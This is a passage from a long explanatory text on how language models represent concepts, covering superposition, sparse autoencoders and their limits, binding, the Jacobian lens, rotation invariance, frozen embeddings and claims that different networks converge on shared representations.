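Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction for one feature, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

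How the network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, it represents the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows how this can work. Let the five directions have length 1 and number them in order around the pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the dot products with the five directions are

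1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU turns these into 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0. Only the right feature is still nonzero, and its value is too low, but somewhat longer vectors would raise it.

The scheme can fail badly when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their vectors add up to a short vector pointing towards feature 2. The output is 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for all the others, so the network reconstructs a feature that was absent and misses the two that were present. At 90% sparsity, two or more features are active in only about 8% of cases, and storing all five is worth the occasional error. At 50% sparsity, two or more would be active in 81% of cases.

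The ReLU is essential for storing more features than the network has dimensions, because it removes small errors. A version of the network without it never stores that many, since interference would always add more error than storing the extra features would remove.

The pentagon also explains polysemantic units. The first coordinate of the vector is positive for features 1, 2 and 5, so a unit at that coordinate responds to all three. Interference does the least harm when the features sharing a unit are rarely active together, and such features may be unrelated.

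Even with superposition, a network may not represent every feature. For equally important features, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the network tends to represent frequent features better, and that most feature vectors have a length near 1 or near 0, meaning the network either stores the feature or drops it. All these results come from small networks with artificial data. They show that superposition can arise through training, but *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about how far the findings extend to real networks.

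### How many features fit

Large vectors have far more room than the pentagon suggests. Take two random directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The squares of each vector's numbers add up to 1, so a typical number has a size of about 1/√*d*, and the product of two such numbers has a size of about 1/*d*. The dot product adds up *d* of these products with random signs. Most of them cancel, and the sum has a typical size of √*d* × 1/*d*, so

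typical cosine ≈ 1/√*d*

In 4,096 dimensions, the size of the hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Among a million random directions, 244 times the number of dimensions, the chance that at least one pair has a cosine beyond ±0.125 is less than one in a thousand. If each feature needed its own unit, only 4,096 features would fit.

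The number of features active at once is a much tighter limit. Suppose *k* features are active, each with a value of 1. The dot product with the direction of an inactive feature should be zero, but interference gives it a typical size of √*k*/64. Let a reading above 0.5 count as "present":

| Features active at once | Typical interference | False readings among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | practically none |
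| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |

A hidden state could thus represent a million possible features, but only if no more than a few dozen are active at a time. These figures are only a rough guide, because training might find better directions than random ones.

### Which coordinates are special

Asking what a unit stands for makes sense only if features have some reason to line up with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a set of coordinates a privileged basis if something in the network's design treats them differently from other directions. Usually this is a non-linear function that acts on each coordinate separately.

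The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. Applying the ReLU in different coordinates therefore changes what the network computes. A feature that has a unit to itself can pass through the ReLU without interference from other features.

Little in training pushes features to line up with the coordinates of a transformer's hidden state, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices that could compensate for a rotation. In a feedforward layer, a matrix first turns the hidden state into a longer list of activations, a non-linear function acts on each of them separately, and a second matrix converts the result back. The non-linear function gives those activations a privileged basis, but the layer's output does not have one.

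A privileged basis encourages features to align with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it, because superposition can outweigh this effect. The 2018 study of individual units tested this in image networks by rotating the activations at random and removing the resulting directions one at a time. The original units were more specialised towards particular classes than the rotated directions, but removing a unit and removing a rotated direction had similar effects on overall accuracy.

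### Circuits made of single units

Doubts about single neurons led researchers to look for other components, mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the outputs of feedforward layers instead of the activations inside them.

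They looked for circuits, small sets of components that are responsible for a behaviour. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each circuit, they fixed every component outside it at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing)

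where the score is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They also made the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the middle activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of the layers' outputs. About 200 of the model's units (14,336 in each of 32 layers) were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Sparse autoencoders need about the same number of components. The result depends partly on a better method of estimating each unit's contribution, since the autoencoders still had a small advantage under an older method.

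Arora and colleagues then traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 units that made a large contribution, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but steering the "state" group did not change its top answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single unit in layer 23 made the model give the state instead of its capital.

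That roughly answers the third question, but few of these units seem to match a concept exactly. According to their automatic descriptions, one unit in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A small circuit shows that a few units matter for one task, but the same units may do quite different things in other tasks.

### Networks built to have simpler units

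Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit has only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many units. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

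One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two units in the first feedforward layer do most of the work:

- The first is positive for both single and double opening marks, so it detects quotation marks.
- The second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.

An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. In general, keeping only a task's circuit preserved the model's performance on that task, and removing only that circuit severely damaged it.

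Even here, units don't quite match concepts one to one. The second unit represents two concepts, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. In another circuit, the size of a component's value represents how deeply lists are nested. That value is an average over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute it and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

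*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have understandable individual roles, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

Gao and colleagues hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and only some of the components kept the same meaning across all the training data. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Making the models wider might fix this, but Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that a small amount of superposition is useful to a network.

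## Can a vector be broken down into a list of concepts?

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to study an existing model, which they can't do with weight-sparse networks because those have to be trained from scratch. The autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. If one vector holds many features in superposition, the dictionary might separate them into directions that each have a meaning a person can name.

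### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the approximation of a hidden state *x* as

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ × *d*ₙ

where each *d* is a learned direction, each *f* is that direction's activation on this input, and *b* is a fixed offset. They call a direction together with its activation a feature. To calculate an activation, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds an offset and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts all these weights, offsets and directions to minimise

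loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second term is a penalty on the activations that pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger *λ* makes the sum shorter but less accurate. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

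For an invented example, suppose that hidden states have two numbers. A mention of an ordinary bridge gives (4, 0), a mention of San Francisco gives (0, 3), and a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge gives (4, 3). A dictionary of three directions could handle them as follows, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two numbers and a negative result counts as zero:

| Direction | Rule for its activation | Ordinary bridge | San Francisco | Golden Gate Bridge |
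|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | *x*₁ − (4/3)*x*₂ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | *x*₂ − (3/4)*x*₁ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (5/4)*x*₁ + (5/3)*x*₂ − 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The approximation is exact in all three cases, since 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). Without the third direction, the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge could still be written exactly as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), but the activations would add up to 7 instead of 5. With *λ* at 1, the third direction therefore lowers the loss from 7 to 5. An activation of 4.5 would lower it further, to 4.75, so the penalty on activations also makes autoencoders underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

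Training produces directions, called features, without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or have a language model do so. Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations fit the labels well, but weak ones fit less well. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present is harder because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

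### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Early work with sparse autoencoders used small models. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, by training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on hidden states from its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the sums of the active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states.

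Feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was less active on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. It was the most active feature on average for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language shown, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

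The researchers then fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, whatever the input, and the model began describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put an altered model online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge's toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

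This direction can therefore be used both to detect the concept and to bring it into the model's output. Nobody had picked the concept before training, and the label came only from passages on which the feature was active. The label still predicted what the feature would do in conversations that had nothing to do with bridges. But the feature's activation never reaches ten times its normal maximum without intervention, so the demonstration provides little evidence about the feature's ordinary role. It also doesn't show that the bridge has only one direction, since in the smallest dictionary a feature for popular tourist attractions responds to the bridge too.

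Other experiments are closer to ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set each active feature to zero in turn. The two features that did most to make *sad* more likely than *happy* were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Another feature was active on computer functions that add numbers. When the researchers gave the model a function that multiplies and raised this feature to five times its maximum, the model said that the function returns 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, as if it added them. The feature caused the error that we would expect from its label, which is more informative than making the model talk about bridges.

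### Larger dictionaries give different lists

If a dictionary recovered the network's own list of concepts, a larger dictionary should add missing concepts and leave the rest as they were. This happens with some features, such as a group of earthquake features that appears in the two larger dictionaries but has no counterpart in the smallest. Other features split as the dictionary grows. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The model was the same for all three, so the number of San Francisco features depends at least partly on the size of the dictionary.

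Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have features than rare ones. Of the 34 million features, about 12 million were ever active in a test on 10 million tokens. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

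Specific features can also take over cases from general ones, which researchers call absorption. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using features for the first letter of a word. In the invented dictionary, the first direction looks like a feature for bridges, but it is inactive on the Golden Gate Bridge because the third direction already includes what that bridge shares with others. Training favors this because the loss is lower with one active feature than with two. Someone who used the apparent bridge feature to find every mention of a bridge would miss the most famous ones, and could not detect the gap from the passages on which the feature is active.

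Training an autoencoder again on the same data can also give a different list. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched between runs. Features that differ from run to run can still be useful descriptions, but they can hardly all be the network's own units.

The labels are weaker evidence than they seem. Also in 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a direction can respond to every occurrence of *bridge* and get a good label. The label then describes a pattern in the text that would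 exist whichever network processed it. This doesn't explain the Golden Gate feature, because a random network wouldn't be expected to represent the bridge's Greek name and its photograph alike, and it produces no coherent text for steering to change.

### Curved concepts in pieces

The circle of months is a difficult case for a method that looks for separate directions. Activations can't be negative, so a dictionary might cover the circle with four directions that point at January, April, July and October. June is then 0.87 × July + 0.5 × April, and no feature stands for June. With twelve directions, one per month, each feature has an obvious label, but nothing in the list shows that June comes before July. Both dictionaries reproduce the circle exactly. The penalty on activations favours the dictionary with twelve directions, because June's activations add up to 1 instead of 1.37.

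In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent line. When they moved a hidden state gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

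They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on the model and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the selected features reproduced it. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is about how many features an autoencoder would need if it stored the shape compactly. Single features covered overlapping stretches of a curve, and several were often largely redundant.

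Most of the autoencoders learned some features that were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Different features also responded to different days. A person reading the list of features would see several separate detectors and might not realise that they belong to one shape.

A test with artificial data suggests that the result depends partly on how many features may be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues mixed circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes in 128 dimensions and varied this number. When about four features could be active, a small fixed group of features could reproduce each shape. With fewer, the shapes broke into pieces, and with many more, redundant features spread over them. A real model contains shapes of many sizes, so one setting is unlikely to suit them all.

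### The defence of sparse autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues also use these curves to defend the method, arguing that many negative findings come from treating single features as concepts when only groups of features make sense. The four directions on the circle of months show how this could explain the differences between runs. Rotating them by 30 degrees, so that they point at February, May, August and November, gives a new dictionary with exactly the same loss over the year. Two runs could therefore find different lists that both describe the circle correctly.

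Curves might also explain why steering with one feature can fail. Pushing June's hidden state towards July with one feature moves it off the circle, where the model's behaviour may be unpredictable. Moving it along the curve would mean combining several features. But if only groups of features have meaning, the dictionary's entries are not a list of concepts, even though the dictionary encodes the hidden states accurately.

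Researchers still have to find the groups, and comparing the features' directions works poorly because two features for neighbouring parts of a curve needn't point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features are active together and which are rarely active at the same time. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without being given them in advance, and found an unfamiliar one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific texts. They still describe such grouping as "a workaround, not a solution", because many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the statistics less clear.

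Another response is to change the autoencoder. The Matryoshka design, introduced in 2025, trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones to keep general features alongside specific ones. Bhalla and colleagues included it among the five kinds of autoencoder they tested, and they report the same scattering of curved concepts across designs.

In 2026, researchers still use the method but disagree about it. Bhalla and colleagues cite its use for debugging deployed models and for finding possible biomarkers in a model of gene regulation. A feature can be useful for these purposes even if the dictionary is incomplete, because researchers can check the hypothesis it suggests by other means. An auditor who needs to know that a concept is absent has a harder problem, because a missing or inactive feature is only weak evidence of absence.

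### Why a sum loses word order

Even if every feature matched one concept perfectly, a list of concepts might not record which role each one plays. A plain sum, like an average of word vectors, is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Separate entries for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" would solve this binding problem, but the list would need an entry for every combination of word and role, and it wouldn't show that the two entries for *dog* have anything in common.

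Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, revive a solution that Paul Smolensky developed for connectionist networks. Every word, or filler, has a vector, and so does every role, such as subject. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number of the filler's vector by every number of the role's vector and arrange the products in a grid. The grids for all the pairs then add up to the representation of the sentence:

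sentence = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

Let *dog* be (1, 0), *man* (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb.

| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum of bindings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0) gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or *dog*, in the first grid and (0, 1), or *man*, in the second. The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. As long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others, each filler can be retrieved exactly with a suitable vector. The scheme still uses a sum, but of bound pairs.

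Zhang and McCoy tested whether real models have this structure, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They trained filler vectors, role vectors and one matrix that converts the grid into a hidden state, to approximate each model's vector for a sentence. For language models, they used the hidden state at the full stop as that vector. The approximation accounted for over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models.

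They also built sparse autoencoders directly from the bindings, with one feature per word and role. In 95% to nearly 100% of comparisons, these features were more active when their concept was present than when it was absent. The range for ordinary trained autoencoders was 73% to 98%. The comparison favours the built versions because the researchers specified in advance which pairs those versions would detect. But it shows that a dictionary can have an internal structure that isn't visible in a flat list.

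In another experiment, they changed the subject of a sentence inside a model by subtracting the binding for one occupation and adding the binding for another. This had almost the same effect as copying the hidden state from a real sentence with the other subject. In OLMo-2-13B, the effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.9998 across layers and token positions.

A good fit alone doesn't establish that the model reuses one vector for *actor* in both roles. In the editing experiment, filler vectors had 128 numbers and role vectors had 4, so the grids had 512 cells for only 159 pairs of word and role. That is enough to give every pair its own unrelated direction, as a flat list would. Stronger evidence comes from an exploratory test in which the approximation also worked for pairs left out of its training, since unrelated directions would give no basis for predicting new pairs. All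 the sentences followed a single template, and the researchers specified the roles by hand, so the account hasn't been tested on sentences with clauses inside clauses.

### Concepts that a model can report

Sparse autoencoders learn directions first and get their labels afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the labels. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculate the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. The formula is

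direction for a token = *J*ᵀ × output vector of the token

where the matrix *J* records how a small change in the hidden state at one layer changes the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They call this the Jacobian lens. The averaging matters because it picks out what a hidden state disposes the model to say in general, whatever it is about to say in one particular text.

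At most about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and their sum never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states. The paper calls the set of such sums the J-space, and most of a hidden state's content lies outside it.

To test how much this small part matters, the researchers computed a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name. A median of 6–7% of this vector's variance was in the J-space. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its choice by editing the hidden states. Swapping the J-space parts of the two concept vectors put the new choice among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Even this small effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

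The definition relies on what the model is disposed to output, so some link to output is guaranteed. The results on unstated reasoning steps are more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider without naming it. *Spider* appeared in the lens, and replacing it with *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a similar test on 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unstated concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the J-space values were held fixed.

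Other uses of the same concept bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped *Spanish* for *French* in the J-space. The model said French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in some form that the swap didn't change, and that form was enough to write in Spanish.

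Information sometimes enters the J-space only when a question requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. Anthropic adds that Claude could still converse normally when researchers suppressed the J-space, though it lost more complex abilities.

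A concept in a hidden state can thus have a small part that the model can report and reason with, and a larger part that serves other purposes. The model's explanation of the concept covers at most the reportable part, and a steering vector may act mainly through that part even when it makes up less than half of the vector. How sharply the two parts divide is uncertain because the lens is an approximation. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. In its basic form, it has directions only for single tokens, so a concept with a longer name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, may be reportable but have no direction of its own in the lens.

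## Is the meaning in the vector or in the network that reads it?

The Jacobian lens labels a hidden state by what that state makes the model likely to say, so the lens needs the rest of the network. Without the network, a hidden state is only a list of numbers, and the same model could have used a completely different list for the same concept. For example, rotating all of a model's vectors and adjusting its weights to match can change the numbers without changing the model's output.

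### Rotating a network

Let *h* be a hidden state of a transformer and *Q* a rotation, a matrix that turns every vector about the origin without changing lengths or angles. Its transpose *Q*ᵀ turns everything back, so *Q*ᵀ*Q* has no effect. Three changes rotate the whole network:

1. Every vector that enters at the bottom, such as a token embedding *e*, becomes *Qe*.
2. Every matrix *R* that reads the hidden state becomes *RQ*ᵀ, including the table of output vectors.
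3. Every matrix *M* that writes to the hidden state becomes *QM*.

The first layer now receives *Qh* instead of *h*. Its reading matrix calculates *RQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Rh*, as before, so nothing inside the layer changes. The layer used to add *Ma* to the hidden state and now adds *QMa*, so the result is *Qh* + *QMa* = *Q*(*h* + *Ma*), the old result rotated. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the output scores stay exactly the same.

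In an invented example with two-number vectors, a quarter turn sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*):

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for *tea* | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Vector for *tyre* | (1, −3) | (3, 1) |
| Weights that read the vector | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Reading for *tea* | 2 | 2 |
| Reading for *tyre* | 4 | 4 |
| What a layer adds to *tea* | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| New reading for *tea* | 0 | 0 |

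The vector (3, 1) stands for tea in one network and for a tyre in another, yet both networks give the same answers to every prompt.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state before another layer reads it, complicate the argument. The simpler kind divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Because a rotation mixes the coordinates, we first have to move these factors into the matrices that read the result. The older kind also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which we can do instead in the matrices that write to the hidden state. These changes don't affect the output, and once we've made them, the argument holds for any rotation. It still doesn't cover the activations inside a feedforward layer, which have a privileged basis.

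The rotation does not change the cosines and distances between hidden states, or anything the network does with them. In other parts of a transformer, even the cosines are arbitrary. An attention layer compares a vector called a query with vectors called keys, and the query and keys affect the output only through their dot products. If the query is (2, 1) and two keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the dot products are 2 and 3, and the cosine between the keys is 0.71. Multiplying the first number of every key by 10 and dividing the query's first number by 10 leaves the dot products at 2 and 3 but raises the cosine between the keys to 0.995.

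Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the cosines between keys to select which tokens to discard, so it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that otherwise behave identically. They also consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the actual model. They accept this, but reply that anyone who generalizes from this geometry must show that it is stable across training runs.

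The rotation argument shows that no particular set of numbers means "tea" wherever it occurs. It doesn't settle how much of the meaning lies in the relations among the vectors and how much lies in how the network uses them.

### Networks that start from meaningless vectors

One way to test how much the network contributes is to give it token embeddings that contain no information about meaning. Bochkov (2025) did this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* by drawing each token in a standard font, shrinking the drawing to a small square and converting its pixels into a vector. These vectors stayed frozen while the rest of the transformer learned from about 9 billion tokens. The vectors clustered mainly by token length, so *cat* would be closer to *cot* than to *kitten*.

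The models learned to write coherent text, and their training error fell along nearly the same curve as with ordinary embeddings. They could even learn with images of random black and white dots, which only identify each token, though this took 5 to 10 times as long.

Bochkov also claims that frozen embeddings improve reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, a model with half a billion parameters scored 22.29% with frozen embeddings and 11.37% with trainable ones. But guessing among four options would average 25%, so neither score is evidence of reasoning. A score as low as 11% more likely reflects trouble with the answer format. Two other models with frozen embeddings scored even lower on the astronomy questions, at 8.0% and 5.1%. The proposed explanation, that trainable embeddings perform worse because they have to encode both form and meaning, therefore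 has little support.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) numbered 49,152 tokens and wrote each number as 16 binary digits. These digits were the token's code, repeated 128 times to fill a vector of 2,048 numbers. Tokens 4 and 5 therefore have nearly the same code, whatever they mean. Bochkov then trained models with about 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats.

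| Test | Learned embeddings | Binary codes | Binary codes, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag, chance 25%) | 57.8% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Choosing a practical solution (PIQA, chance 50%) | 72.7% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.7% | 42.8% | 44.5% |

In the last column, each code has the typical length of a new embedding at the start of training. Another version, which scrambled the codes so that different tokens shared digits, scored close to the plain codes. A version with an extra layer, which used about two-thirds of the parameters saved on the embedding table, still did worse than the model with learned embeddings on all three tests. Each version was run only once, so small differences between the codes may be due to chance.

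*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) reports a smaller study, with three runs per version, in which the codes did slightly better than learned embeddings. Average perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 2.36 with the codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. The paper doesn't claim that this difference is reliable.

A language model can evidently work without meaning in its token embeddings, although learned embeddings help the larger models by a few percentage points. But these models still learn a full table of meaningful output vectors, with about 100 million numbers in the larger models, and their early layers can turn each input code into whatever hidden state the later layers use. The experiments move the learned content out of the input table, but they don't show that an ordinary token embedding carries no meaning.

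These experiments also reverse the ones that taught new words to frozen networks, because here the network adapts to fixed vectors. In both cases the vector and the network have to fit each other, and training can produce that fit by changing either one.

### Relations instead of coordinates

If relations are what survive a rotation, we can describe a vector by its relations alone. Moschella and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name of relative representations. As Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, explains, the method chooses a set of reference items, called anchors, and replaces the vector of an item *z* with the list

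(cos(*z*, anchor 1), cos(*z*, anchor 2), …, cos(*z*, anchor *k*))

where each cosine is between the two items' vectors. In the example above, *tea* and *tyre* have a cosine of 0 both before and after the quarter turn. With enough varied anchors, the list locates an item much as distances to known landmarks locate a place on a map. It allows comparisons between two networks, provided that both have vectors for the same anchors and arrange their items in a similar way.

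In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. To test this, researchers take pictures with captions and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair, they find the ten pictures nearest to its picture in the vision model's space and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's space, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share 10/1,023 of the neighbours on average, or about 1%.

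Other measures compare the complete tables of similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on these measures for reasons unrelated to shared structure. In a space with many more dimensions than there are items, almost every item is perpendicular to every other. Both models' tables then show each item as similar only to itself, so the tables resemble each other. Deeper models also have an advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and having more layers makes it more likely that some pair will match by chance.

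Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer go with their captions. They repeat the whole analysis on many such shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = (raw score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if the raw score is below *τ*. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.14.

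Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, scores on linear CKA, a common measure based on complete tables, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. After it, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items are close together but not on how close they are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

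The correction affects the original evidence less than these figures suggest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had reported only a very weak trend with CKA, so their argument already relied on shared neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. However, agreement between a vision model and a language model remains well below agreement between two models of the same kind.

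Yao and colleagues apply their point about changes of coordinates here too. Convergence on a set of test items is almost trivial if any invertible linear map counts as harmless and the models have at least as many dimensions as there are items. If only rotations count, convergence is a demanding standard that models with different designs are unlikely to meet exactly.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which separately trained JEPAs must agree up to a rotation. These networks learn from pairs of inputs showing the same thing, such as two views of one scene. If both models' pairs connect the same states of the same world, the models are trained on the same problem in different coordinates. The theorem explains how agreement could arise without either network copying the other, but real collections of text and pictures don't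 record exactly the same facts.

### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Relative representations need anchors that both networks have seen. Translating between networks without any shared items would be stronger evidence that the relations carry information on their own. Researchers had already done this for word vectors in different languages. They found a rotation without using translated pairs, and it was enough to translate words.

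Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to embeddings of whole passages with a method called vec2vec. They took two encoders and gave each a million passages that the other never received. A translation network then learned to convert vectors from one space into the other. It had to satisfy several conditions:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
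- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

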